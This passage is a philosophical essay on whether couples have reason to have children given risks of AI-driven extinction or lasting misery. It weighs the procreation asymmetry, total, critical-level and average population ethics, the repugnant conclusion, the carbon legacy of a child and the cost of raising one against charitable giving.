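In 2009 McMahan found the weak version of the asymmetry hard to accept, because it implied that the reason to create some number of happy people would outweigh the reason to save one existing person's life. Yet he also thought the prospects for a compelling defence of the full asymmetry were "not promising". He had chosen the weak version by the time he wrote *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024). There he ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest: not to harm someone who exists anyway, not to create someone whose life would contain an equivalent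 harm, to benefit someone who exists anyway, and to create someone whose life would contain an equivalent benefit. He considers the first two about equally strong, and he thinks the last is still a real reason.

McMahan admits that this ranking has awkward results. Suppose harms count twice as much as benefits, and a life contains 10 units of good and 6 of bad. The life is worth living, but it scores minus 2, so it would be wrong to create it. Creating enough people with such lives would then be worse than creating one person whose life was miserable. McMahan thinks he may be able to avoid this conclusion. He also thinks our intuitions about creating people are so confused that we will have to give up some of them in any case.

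The intuition that nobody has a duty to have a child seems safe, but it doesn't require the asymmetry. Pregnancy is risky and raising a child takes twenty years, so people could be free to decline even if the child's happiness counted for quite a lot. Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry is false and that common sense doesn't really support it. Readers can test their own view by imagining that creating a happy person involved no risk or effort and took a second. If they would still see no reason to do it, they probably accept the asymmetry.

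### When any chance of misery counts

R. I. Sikora argued in 1978 that the asymmetry implies it would be better to let humanity die out. Some people in any large generation will be miserable, and under the asymmetry their misery counts against creating that generation while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing. Sikora took this as a reason to reject the asymmetry. Nils Holtug repeated the argument in 2004, writing that "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing" (quoted in Mogensen 2021, *Do not go gentle*).

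A single uncertain birth raises the same problem. Suppose the very bad life in the running case is worth minus 1,000 units. Its 1% chance then counts 10 units against having the child. The 89% chance of eighty good years would ordinarily count 71.2 units in favour, but on this reading of the asymmetry, neither those years nor the ten happy years before a sudden extinction count in favour at all. The child's prospects therefore count against her birth by 10 units. If the chance of a very bad life were one in a million, they would still count against it, by a thousandth of a unit.

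Thomas imagines a coin toss that determines how well Eve's life would go if she were created. If the coin lands heads or tails, her life will be worth 100. If it lands on its edge, her life will be slightly bad, worth minus 1. An agent who tries to minimise expected harm must not create her, because creating her involves a tiny expected harm that creating nobody avoids. Thomas calls this a radical and unwanted form of anti-natalism.

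Parents could still appeal to other people's interests. If having the child were worth five good years to each parent, that would exactly balance the 10 units in the running case. But as McMahan notes, having children would then be a basically selfish activity that always needed an excuse. Even a couple expecting a healthy baby in the safest decade in history would need an excuse for the baby's sake, which is strange. As with Benatar's argument, the conclusion would be the same without AI.

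### How happiness can offset misery

The argument assumes that if the happiness in a person's life gives us no reason to create her, it can't make up for the bad things in her life either. McMahan separates these two functions, the second of which is called *offsetting*. Common sense seems to allow offsetting even if happiness gives us no reason to create anyone. Nobody thinks a toothache at thirty makes a happy life wrong to create, and the obvious explanation is that the good parts outweigh the toothache, even if they don't oblige anyone to create the life.

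McMahan objects that the separation is ad hoc. When we help people who already exist, benefits both cancel harms and give us reasons to act, and he asks why they would lose the second function when we create someone. Thomas partly answers this with a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Some reasons require us to act, while others only justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. For example, if someone attacks me for my wallet, the danger to me can justify hitting him but doesn't require it, since I could let him take the wallet. The happiness of a future child may work the same way, justifying some risk of misery without requiring anyone to have the child.

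Pummer builds on this distinction in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where he holds that the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. This doesn't fully answer McMahan, because it doesn't explain why happiness has only the permitting role here. But it shows that people already accept the same distinction in other parts of morality.

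Applied to risk, offsetting leads to what Thomas calls the *Expectational Asymmetry*. We ought not to create people if they would all have bad lives in expectation, and we may create them, but don't have to, if they would all have good lives in expectation. Eve's life in the coin example is worth almost 100 in expectation, so creating her is permissible. Having the child in the running case is also permissible, because her life is worth 62.2 units in expectation (72.2 from the good outcomes minus 10 from the bad one). Thomas allows a more cautious version that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but misery would have to count more than seven times as much as happiness for the running case to come out negative.

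Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion about the value of outcomes without assuming that happiness can offset misery. He first considers what it means for adding a person to be "neutral". Suppose that adding a person with a life worth 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and that the same is true of adding that person with a life worth 6. Then the two additions must be equally good. But the second is better, because the person is better off. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, writes that a world in which she doesn't have a third child is exactly as good as one in which she does. She is right to restrict this claim, since it would otherwise run into the same problem.

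Following the philosopher John Broome, Mogensen suggests that a neutral addition makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. A career in music may compare with one in law in this way: a slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. Mogensen then compares three outcomes:

| Outcome | First person, who exists anyway | Second person | Third person |
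|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds two people with lives worth living, so according to the asymmetry A is not better than B. C is plausibly better than B, because the third person gains four units and the second loses two. If A were better than C, it would then also be better than B, which it isn't. So A is not better than C, even though C includes a miserable person and A doesn't. Sikora and Holtug assumed that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Mogensen shows that people who accept the asymmetry already have good reason to reject that assumption. He makes the same reply to Benatar, who admits that a life with no pain would be no worse than never existing.

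The same reasoning applies to one child with several possible futures. Suppose a couple could guarantee their daughter a life worth exactly 1 unit. Having her would then be a neutral addition, so having no child would not be better. In the running case, her life has an expected value of 62.2 units, which is a better prospect for her than a guaranteed 1, so having no child can't be better than having her in that case either. This doesn't show that having her is better than having no child, but the asymmetry doesn't require that.

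Broome considers this result a reason to give up on neutrality. He calls it "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things, including harms to people who exist anyway. If one person has a welfare of 5, and a second person's arrival leaves both of them with 4, the same kind of argument implies that the outcome isn't worse, despite the first person's loss. Many people would accept this when the first person is a boy who now has to share a bedroom with his sister. It is harder to accept when the loss is large. Thomas's paper and talk describe both *soft* views, on which the happiness of new people can justify some cost to existing people, and *hard* views, on which it can't. The running case requires only that a child's happiness can offset her own possible misery, which hard views can also allow.

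Mogensen's argument also does not justify every gamble. It applies to outcome C because C is better than an outcome in which everyone has a life worth living. If the second person's life were worth minus 1,000, C would be worse than B, and the argument would not apply. Nor would it apply to a child whose possible futures are bad enough to make her expected welfare negative.

### Sudden extinction and catastrophes that people survive

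These views have very different implications for different catastrophes. In the next table, the very bad life is again valued at minus 1,000. The third column includes only the chance of misery, as in Sikora's argument, while in the last column happiness can offset misery.

| Chance of death at ten | Chance of a very bad life | If only misery counts | If happiness can offset misery |
|---|---|---|---|
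| 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 1% | −10 | 62.2 |
| 50% | 1% | −10 | 34.2 |
| 10% | 10% | −100 | −35 |

If only misery counts in deciding whether to have a child, raising the child's chance of a sudden, painless death from 10% to 50% makes no difference. Even if she were certain to die that way at ten, her parents would have no reason, for her sake, not to have her. On the deprivation account, an early death is bad because it prevents good years. So if the absence of eighty good years is no reason against remaining childless, the absence of the last seventy is little reason against having a child who would enjoy the first ten.

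If happiness can offset misery, early death matters a little, because it removes happy years that would help justify the 1% risk of a very bad life. But in the running case, the chance of sudden death would have to rise to almost 99% before the child's prospects became negative, while the chance of a very bad life would have to rise only to about 7%.

The complaint view and variabilism usually agree, as long as they compare only the options open to the parents. A girl who dies at ten in an extinction has lost seventy years, and she has a very serious complaint against whoever built the machine that killed her. But her parents' only alternative was not to have her, and she has lost nothing compared with never existing, so she has no complaint against them. If she had instead been left in lasting misery, she would have a complaint against them too, because they could have avoided it by not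 having her.

The implications of Frick's view are less clear because they depend on what it means for a life to go well enough. If the life only has to be worth living, ten happy years are enough. If it has to include growing up, a child who dies early falls short of the standard, and each increase in extinction risk strengthens the reason not to have children. The comparison with promises doesn't settle which standard is right. A parent who thinks that having a child means promising that the child will grow up should take extinction much more seriously than the table suggests, though for most of history parents could not have relied on keeping such a promise.

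Extinction still matters. Contractualists think an act is wrong when it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that they can object to the pain, death and psychological trauma that extinction would bring to existing people, but not to the loss of future people or of civilisation as such. A child is one of those existing people once she is born, so her parents can consistently think that the danger was no reason not to have her and that hardly anything now matters more than protecting her from it.

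A survivable catastrophe gives parents more reason not to have a child only to the extent that it could leave her with a life not worth living. If most survivors would be glad to be alive, it adds little reason. Thomas similarly concludes that, in public policy, many versions of the asymmetry support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even when they give us no reason to add good ones. For parents, this can make a small risk of lasting misery matter more than a large risk of extinction, the reverse of how people usually rank them. One prospective parent might share Irving's 50% estimate but expect a quick end and almost no chance of lasting misery. Another might put extinction at 1% and a lifetime under a brutal, permanent dictatorship at 10%. On these views, the second has more reason to remain childless for the child's sake.

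## Applying the total view

On the total view, eighty good years are a reason to have a child, just as a lifetime of misery is a reason not to. The view measures an outcome by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

$$V = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N$$

Here $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, and $N$ is the number of people. If a couple have a daughter and nobody else's welfare changes, $V$ changes by her welfare. They can't know how her life will go, so they have to use her expected welfare. In the running case, that is 62.2 units if the very bad life is again worth minus 1,000. So the total view favours having her, leaving aside her effects on her parents and other people.

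This also solves the puzzle in Schell's book about why the loss of all future people would be terrible if nothing is lost when a couple decide not to create one of them. On the total view, the world loses one good life through the couple's decision and billions through extinction. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that if our descendants would be numerous and reasonably happy, the deaths of everybody now alive would be only a small part of the loss.

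*Against Anti-natalism* defends the view by arguing that if not having a happy child is no loss because nobody is deprived, then not having a miserable child is no gain because nobody is spared. McMahan doubts the asymmetry on much the same grounds. The argument doesn't refute Frick, who gives a separate reason for treating happiness and misery differently.

The total view has the uncomfortable implication that a doctor who saves a girl with 62 good years ahead of her does about as much good as a couple who have the child in the running case, because both add about the same amount of welfare. Most people think saving the girl matters more. Supporters of the total view can partly explain this, because a death devastates a family and nobody mourns a child who was never conceived. But they can't say that the girl's future matters more simply because she already exists.

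### What is best and what is required

Many people reject the total view because they think it would oblige everyone to have as many children as possible. In *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy*, Chappell replies that nobody reasons this way about anything else. Giving a kidney to a stranger on dialysis does a great deal of good. Most of us have no duty to do it, but we don't conclude that the stranger's life is worthless. He thinks pregnancy alone is probably a greater burden than donating a kidney.

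The total view only ranks outcomes. It produces a duty when combined with the claim that people must always bring about the best outcome they can, as total utilitarians traditionally hold. Even then, the duty would be to do the most good overall, and the twenty years of money and effort spent raising a child might do more good elsewhere.

Most people think morality allows them to favour their own lives to some extent. In 1982 Scheffler proposed that people may count their own interests several times as heavily as other people's. Suppose a woman who doesn't want a child would lose the equivalent of ten good years by having one. The sum still favours having the child, by 62.2 units to 10. But if she may multiply her own loss by seven, it comes to 70, and she may decline. A woman who would lose only one good year would need a multiplier of more than 62, which is hard to defend as ordinary self-concern.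 Her right to decide what happens to her body protects her better, since it doesn't depend on how much she would lose.

Alex McLaughlin, whose work Chappell criticised, replied that he had never said the view imposes a duty. He worried that it encourages moralising about a choice that should be free of it, and he pointed out that moralised views of childbearing have helped to keep women subordinate. Chappell thinks people can see having children as a good thing to do without blaming anyone who doesn't. Individuals can do this, and most people already treat kidney donation this way. But women have long been pressed to have children, which is not true of donating kidneys, so McLaughlin has good reason to be wary of governments that adopt the idea. This supports caution about policy but leaves open whether a happy life adds value to the world.

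### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view involves enormous populations. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with excellent lives worth 80 units each, for a total of 800 billion units. In a second world, nothing bad happens to anyone, but each life is worth only a tenth of a unit because it contains almost nothing good. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, recalls his earlier suggestion that the only good things in such a life might be "muzak and potatoes". If the second world has more than 8 trillion people, its total is higher, so the total view ranks it above the first.

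The total view implies what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*. It holds that for any large population of people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit compared the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which together could hold more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

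Giving up the total view isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, stress that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out one argument for it. The first step adds 10 billion people at 40 units to the 10 billion at 80. The original people lose nothing and the newcomers have good lives, so the change doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step brings everybody to 65, which improves the total, the average and equality. So 20 billion people at 65 seem better than 10 billion at 80, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to muzak and potatoes.

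A couple who have a happy child take the first step of the argument, so anyone who thinks they don't make the world worse has already accepted half of it. But someone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral, making the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, has to accept only that the larger population is not worse.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and distrust the reaction against it. They argue that people can't picture trillions of lives, that they imagine themselves in the smaller and happier world, and that they hear "barely worth living" as "bad". Parfit rejected the point about large numbers. He thought we don't need to picture all these lives to understand the belief that no number of them would be better than the smaller and happier world.

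In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues) agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They took no common position on whether the conclusion is true. They also report that Parfit, late in life, called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake because a strong argument can have an implausible conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022) add in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some highly plausible principle.

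Parfit still hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion. He suggested that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, although each drab life adds some value. The usual objection is that excellent and drab lives lie on a continuum. If we turn an excellent life into a drab one by replacing the best things in it one at a time, there must be a step where some number of the better lives outweighs any number of the slightly worse ones, even though the two could differ by as little as a pinprick. Parfit answered that such comparisons are imprecise, so there is a wide zone in which neither life is better, and no sharp threshold. Even if this works, Rozas (2024) argues that views of this kind can't avoid a *very* repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people in misery.

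A couple deciding whether to have one child can reasonably give the objection less weight than philosophers do, because they aren't choosing between populations of 10 billion and 8 trillion, and a life worth 62.2 units is far better than a life of muzak and potatoes. But the objection gives them reason to look more closely at how the total view adds up well-being. On the total view, eight children who each have ten happy years are worth exactly as much as one person who has eighty. Parfit found it less repugnant to fill a world with very short happy lives than with long drab ones, since the short lives would still contain some of the best things in life. Even so, he thought a life of one happy day would be too brief to be good.

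### A short childhood below the critical level

The critical-level view gives long lives more credit. It counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level $c$, and subtracts that level from each person's welfare:

$$V = (w_1 - c) + (w_2 - c) + \dots + (w_N - c)$$

If $c$ is zero, this is the total view. Economists developed the general family, beginning with Blackorby and Donaldson's *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). A positive $c$ can block the repugnant conclusion, because lives barely worth living then count against a population. It also makes one long life better than several short ones with the same total welfare, which some supporters cite as a reason to adopt it.

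Suppose the level is 20 units. In the running case, an ordinary life contributes 80 minus 20, or 60. A childhood that ends at ten contributes 10 minus 20, or minus 10, although it is a good life for the child who has it. The very bad life contributes minus 1,020. Multiplying by the probabilities gives:

$$0.89 \times 60 + 0.10 \times (-10) + 0.01 \times (-1020) = 42.2$$

Having the child is still an improvement, but extinction now counts against it much more heavily than on the total view. In the last column of this table, the chance of the very bad life stays at 1% while the chance of sudden death at ten rises.

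| Critical level | Value of ten happy years | Value of a full life | Value of the running case | Chance of death at ten that makes it negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 10 | 80 | 62.2 | 99% |
| 20 | −10 | 60 | 42.2 | 70% |
| 40 | −30 | 40 | 22.2 | 42% |
| 60 | −50 | 20 | 2.2 | 13% |

Someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate should therefore think having a child makes the world better if the level is 20 and worse if it is 40. Nobody has a convincing way to choose the level. It has to be high enough to exclude drab lives and low enough to include clearly good ones. A level of 60 implies that a woman who has a happy life and dies at 59 has made the world slightly worse by existing, which is very hard to believe.

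Even with a critical level of 20, each happy childhood that ends at ten counts as minus 10, so creating 103 such children would be worse than creating one person with the very bad life. Critics call this kind of result the *sadistic conclusion*. Parfit thought the name unfair, because supporters of critical levels would regret the misery too, but he couldn't see how the view could be true. Another version gives lives between zero and the critical level no value either way. Parfit objected that, under this version, it would be no worse if people in that range had barely tolerable lives instead of fairly good ones.

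The critical level captures the common reaction that bringing a child into the world for ten years isn't much of an achievement, even if she enjoys them, but it does so by counting her happy life as making the world worse. People who react this way may really be thinking of the seventy years she would lose, which the total view already leaves out of the sum.

### Averages and crowded worlds

The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, $V/N$, where $V$ is total welfare and $N$ is the number of people. It avoids the repugnant conclusion. Adding a person raises the average if her welfare is above it and lowers it if her welfare is below. In a large population, the average view therefore has much the same implications for adding one person as a critical-level view with the critical level set at the existing average.

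The answer then depends on whose welfare goes into the average. If everyone else has 80 good years, the child in the running case lowers the average, even though she harms nobody and probably enjoys her life. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, she probably raises it, because so many of them died in childhood. Whether a couple should have a baby in 2027 could then depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) excludes this dependence with an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead, and uses the axiom to derive critical-level principles.

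Parfit's case of Hell Three is even worse for the average view. Most people in it have lives much worse than nothing, and their tyrants promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. Having children would raise the average, so the view implies that people should have them. Most philosophers consider this a decisive objection, though Mogensen and several colleagues found that other people are less sure. Participants shown concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable people if this raised the average. When asked in the abstract, they leaned slightly against it, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Almost nobody deciding whether to have a child would say that other people's misery makes it acceptable to create more.

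One compromise view gives each extra happy life less weight as the population grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on such a view, Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than we have today. But Parfit argues that misery can't plausibly matter less just because many other people are already miserable, so a bad life has to keep its full weight. Suppose happy lives now count at a tenth of their welfare. In the running case, the good outcomes shrink from 72.2 units to about 7.2, while the very bad life still subtracts 10, so having the child makes the world worse. After a catastrophe that left few survivors, happy lives would count for more, and having the child could make the world better.

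### Descendants and the danger

Catastrophic risk affects the total in two ways. It lowers the child's expected welfare, from 80 units in a safe world to 62.2 in the running example, and it may prevent her from having children. On the total view, her descendants' welfare counts as much as hers. It is hard to work out how much of that welfare one couple's decision adds, because every grandchild has four grandparents. A simple rule credits each parent with half of each child. If all couples have two children, one birth then accounts for one life in each later generation.

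In a safe world, ten generations of descendants at 80 units each would have a total welfare of 800 units. In the running case, the child has an 89% chance of growing up in ordinary conditions, so if the danger never returns, the expected welfare of her descendants is 712 units. The risk lowers their expected welfare by 88 units and hers by 17.8, but the total is still far above zero.

These sums depend on what happens long after the parents have died. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a decade, humanity would have about a 73% chance of surviving each thirty-year generation, and the expected number of later generations would be about 2.7, even with no limit on how far ahead we count. At 1% a decade, it would be about 33. Low birth rates have a similar effect. With 1.5 children per couple, each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, and one birth leads to only three more lives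 even if no catastrophe happens.

Descendants could also inherit a terrible world. Suppose the 1% outcome is a dictatorship that ruins the lives of ten later generations as well. Each ruined life would have to be worth about minus 7,130 units to cancel the good outcomes. This is close to the minus 7,220 for the child alone, because counting descendants increases the good and the bad by similar proportions. With a 50% chance of early death and a 10% chance of lasting misery, the figure is about minus 325, and a total view could easily count against having the child. People who hold the view should therefore hesitate if they think very bad outcomes are likely, or so extreme that no ordinary happiness could make up for them, but not merely because there is a large chance of sudden extinction.

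Descendants are still a weak reason for a particular couple to have a child. Their children and grandchildren will make their own decisions, and the estimate for ten generations is little more than a guess. A couple who mainly wanted to increase total wellbeing would care far more about whether humanity survives than about adding one person.

### The case for more people

The most prominent recent argument for larger populations comes from the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso in *After the Spike* (2025). Most people now live in countries where couples have fewer than two children on average. If that continues, the world's population will peak within decades and then shrink with every generation. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and on this path the total ever born would be below 150 billion. Spears and Geruso argue that a stable population would be better than a shrinking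 one, partly because more people produce more ideas that improve everyone's life, and partly because it is better for more good lives to be lived.

Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, praises a thought experiment from the book in which half the people you love had never existed. You wouldn't miss them in that world, but when you compare it with this one, you are right to be glad that they are here. The example makes the value of a possible person vivid, though some of the gladness surely comes from being attached to these particular people, since few of us regret not having twice as many friends.

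A larger population would also contain more people with severe depression and more people living through wars. On the total view, it can still be better, but only if the good lives outweigh the bad ones. The argument for more people therefore depends on how most lives go, and someone who expects AI to make most lives much worse has a reason to reject it.

The population forecast is of little use to a couple worried about the next ten years, because it assumes that humanity survives until the decline. The moral argument applies more easily to their situation, since a 10% chance of an early death is no reason to think that an otherwise good life is no longer worth adding.

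Sciubba (2026), in *The Depopulation Panic*, welcomes Spears and Geruso's insistence that "Nobody should be forced or required to have a baby" but thinks their moral argument is a weak guide to action, because people can agree that a stable population would be good for the world without wanting more children themselves. She also fears that governments will treat childbearing as a civic virtue and use the argument to restrict contraception. Governments have also used coercion to reduce births. In Peru in the 1990s, officials forcibly sterilised some 300,000 women. Spears and Geruso argue that coercion doesn't work, and Chappell's *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* describes their comparison of Chinese birth rates under the one-child policy with those of countries without one.

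Spears and Geruso write that deciding what to do about depopulation is different from choosing the size of your own family. Sciubba replies that family sizes add up to the world's population. She is right that they add up, but that doesn't determine which couples should have the children. A couple can believe that the world would be better with more happy people and still leave it to others to have children, just as someone can be glad that people donate kidneys without donating one.

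## Counting the effects on everyone else

A couple may believe that their daughter would probably be glad to be alive and still worry about how her life would harm other people. Participants in the climate debate have examined this worry most closely, by considering the emissions of a child and her descendants.

### How one child became sixty tonnes

The figure of around sixty tonnes a year that Oliver cites goes back to a calculation by Murtaugh and Schlax, two researchers at Oregon State University, in *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009). They assume that people are responsible for their descendants' emissions in proportion to how closely they are related. Each parent is therefore responsible for half of a child's emissions, a quarter of a grandchild's, and $(1/2)^n$ of those of a descendant $n$ generations away.

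They then simulated thousands of family lines using the United Nations' fertility forecasts. On average, an American child added 470 years of life to the total attributed to each parent. The child's own life accounts for about 40 of those years, and later generations account for the rest. At roughly 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year, the American rate in 2005, those 470 years add 9,441 tonnes, or 5.7 times what the parent emits in her own lifetime. For a child in Bangladesh, the total is 56 tonnes.

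Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, expressed the total as a saving for each year of the parent's life, to compare having one fewer child with habits such as recycling. Their figure of 58.6 tonnes a year matches the simple average of Murtaugh and Schlax's results for the United States (118 tonnes), Russia (34) and Japan (24). Living without a car saves 2.4 tonnes a year, and eating only plants saves 0.8. The average American emitted about 16 tonnes a year at the time. By this method, having one fewer child could save her more than three times that amount, which is possible only because most of the savings come from people who would live after her.

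### What happens if emissions fall

The famous figure of 9,441 tonnes depends on Americans emitting at the 2005 rate for centuries. Murtaugh and Schlax thought this was probably unsustainable, and they also reported a lesser-known scenario in which emissions fall to half a tonne per person by 2100, which cuts the total by 94%.

In the University of Bristol's *Why parents shouldn't be saddled with environmental guilt for having children*, the philosophers Martin Sticker and Felix Pinkert apply the same reasoning to a country that reaches net zero by 2050. A child born there in 2022 would emit for 28 years at a steadily falling rate, equal to 14 years at today's rate. Each parent is responsible for half of that, or seven years' worth, and later generations add nothing. For an American parent, this is about 110 tonnes.

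| Assumption about emissions | Tonnes added to each American parent's total |
|---|---|
| They rise by half by 2100 | 12,730 |
| They stay at the 2005 rate for ever | 9,441 |
| They fall to half a tonne per person by 2100 | 562 |
| They fall to zero by 2050 | about 110 |

Governments are behind on their net-zero promises, so the last row is optimistic. But the top two rows now look much too high. Pont (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *How Much CO2 is a Child?* using newer emissions scenarios, finding that a child's carbon legacy in developed countries is far smaller than the famous figure and comparable to the effects of other individual actions.

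The effect is also small for the whole world. In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) compared a future in which the population shrinks, as demographers expect, with one in which it settles above today's level. By 2200 the two futures differ by billions of people but by less than 0.1°C of warming, even if the world decarbonises so slowly that warming passes 4°C. A change in birth rates takes generations to have much effect on population size, and by then each person emits far less. The Musk Foundation helped to fund the study, and Elon Musk campaigns for higher birth rates, so the argument needs checking. It holds up because it depends mostly on timing and very little on the details of the climate model.

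One child's emissions still do some harm. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause about one additional death by 2100. An American child who emitted for 28 years on the way to net zero would add about 224 tonnes, or a twentieth of a death. If each death took forty good years from someone, her emissions would take about two from other people. That loss is small beside the 62.2 units that her own life is worth in the running case, for anyone who counts those units in her favour.

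### Whose emissions they are

Critics also object to attributing descendants' emissions to parents at all. In a comment on *The climate mitigation gap*, Philippe van Basshuysen and Eric Brandstedt complained that the method counts the same emissions several times. In their *Reply to Comment on 'The climate mitigation gap'* (2018), Wynes and Nicholas called the criticisms of how they had attributed emissions useful.

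Pinkert and Sticker (2020), in *Procreation, Footprint and Responsibility for Climate Change*, use an imaginary world of three people to show the problem with counting a child's emissions in both her own footprint and her parents'. Abel, Berenice and their daughter Chantelle each emit 1,000 tonnes, and the atmosphere can safely absorb 3,000. If each parent's footprint also includes half of Chantelle's emissions, the three footprints are 1,500, 1,500 and 1,000 tonnes. They total 4,000, so the family seems to have exceeded the safe limit, although it emitted only 3,000.

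Assigning all of Chantelle's emissions to her parents would correct the total, but then she could fly around the world every month and have a footprint of zero. A more sensible division makes parents responsible only until the child grows up. Van Basshuysen estimated that this adds 45 tonnes to each parent's footprint, which is less than a driver saves over a lifetime by switching to a more efficient car. Even that estimate may be too high, because parents of young children tend to give up some activities that produce emissions, such as scuba-diving holidays.

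Pinkert and Sticker recommend distinguishing a person's carbon *footprint*, the share of the atmosphere's capacity she uses up, from her carbon *impact*, the difference her choices make to total emissions. Several people can share responsibility for the same impact, just as two assassins who each supply half of a poison are both responsible for one death. Having a child can therefore greatly increase the parents' impact without adding to their footprint.

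But having a large impact is not always wrong. Pinkert and Sticker describe Roxanne, a brilliant surgeon whose patients survive because of her and go on to drive, fly and have children. Her impact is enormous, but nobody thinks she should stop operating. They also describe Honest Tony, who persuades people with no wish for a car to buy one. He cycles to work and has a tiny carbon footprint, but he is partly to blame for his customers' emissions. Anyone who objects on climate grounds to having children has to show that parents are more like Tony than Roxanne.

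Parents resemble Roxanne in one important way: they bring about a person's whole life rather than a dispensable purchase. But her patients already exist and would otherwise die. How much this difference matters depends on whether a happy life counts in favour of creating someone, so the carbon figures can't settle the question by themselves.

### Rieder's small families

The American philosopher Travis Rieder has made the best-known moral case for having fewer children because of climate change. He isn't indifferent to family life. When MPR News profiled him in *Should we be having kids in the age of climate change?* (2016), he had a two-year-old daughter, and his wife had always wanted a big family.

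The Overpopulation Project's *Toward a small family ethic* sets out three principles that Rieder relies on. The first is that people should not contribute to massive, systematic harms, however small their own contribution. The second is that it is unfair for the rich to cause most of the damage while the poor suffer most from it. The third is that parents have a duty to protect the interests of their possible children, who would have to live in the damaged world. Rieder thinks people have a fundamental interest in becoming parents, so he does not conclude that everyone should remain childless. But he thinks that after one or two children, having another no longer serves such an interest.

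Rieder also compared the 9,441 tonnes with the one tonne a passenger adds by flying from Washington to Paris. Pinkert and Sticker think he can drop this comparison and keep his principles, but the principles would then have to be persuasive without a frightening number. The principle about contributing to harm is the weakest, because it seems to apply to Roxanne too. The principle of fairness is much stronger, but it requires rich people to consume less before it requires them to have fewer children.

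In their reply, *My Child, Whose Emissions?* (2025), Olsaretti and Trifan concede more to Rieder's side than Pinkert and Sticker do. They compare Pat and Pam, who recycle, live without a car and have a child, with Noa and Neil, who drive an SUV, fly often and have none. Noa and Neil use more than their fair share of the atmosphere, which would be wrong even if everyone else behaved well. Pat and Pam can have at least one child and stay within their share, so if they do wrong, it is only because other people are failing to cut emissions and somebody has to make up for it. Olsaretti and Trifan think a version of this view is defensible. It is harsh, though, because Pat and Pam would have to give up having a child to make up for the emissions of people like Noa and Neil.

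### Why AI is different

None of these arguments gives a couple much reason to avoid having a child because of AI. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so every extra person who burns fuel makes climate change slightly worse, but the danger from advanced AI depends mainly on what a few companies and governments do.

The same is true of nuclear war, which does not become noticeably more likely when the population grows by one. A pandemic needs people to infect, but one more person among eight billion makes almost no difference to whether it starts or how far it spreads. The child will almost certainly neither design a virus nor invent a vaccine, and her parents cannot know which of the two is more likely.

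If having a child makes a catastrophe more likely, it does so by leaving the parents with less money to give away and less time to work.

### The money a child costs

Rachels (2014), in *The immorality of having children*, argues that having a child is immoral because raising one costs about $227,000, and that money would do far more good if the parents spent it on famine relief. The argument extends the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 claim that affluent people should give up luxuries to save others from starvation. Benatar (2020), in *Famine, Affluence, and Procreation*, agrees that Singer's principles imply that the rich should stop having children.

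The comparison favours donating the money over spending it on raising a child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life through the best programmes costs very roughly $5,000, so donating $227,000 could save about 45 people. If each of them gained sixty good years, they would gain 2,700 in total, compared with 62.2 for the child in the running case. Even large errors in these numbers wouldn't reverse the result.

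A common objection is that this argument condemns nearly everything, including buying a cup of coffee and the time Rachels spent on his paper. It does, but a child costs so much more than coffee that it makes sense to ask about having children first. A better reply is that most people who stay childless spend the money on themselves, so the couple are not choosing between a child and 45 lives. By the same rough figures, parents who give away an extra $5,200 over their child's childhood do about as much good for strangers as the child's life is worth to her. Rachels's argument shows that rich people should give much more than they do, and many parents could give that much even though many childless people don't.

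The danger from AI hardly affects this comparison. Extinction would kill the children the charity saved as well as the child the couple might have had, so the risk lowers the expected value of both by a similar proportion. The risk might be a reason to give the money sooner. A donor who expects ten dangerous years should prefer a charity that helps people this year to one that builds a university.

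### Time away from the work

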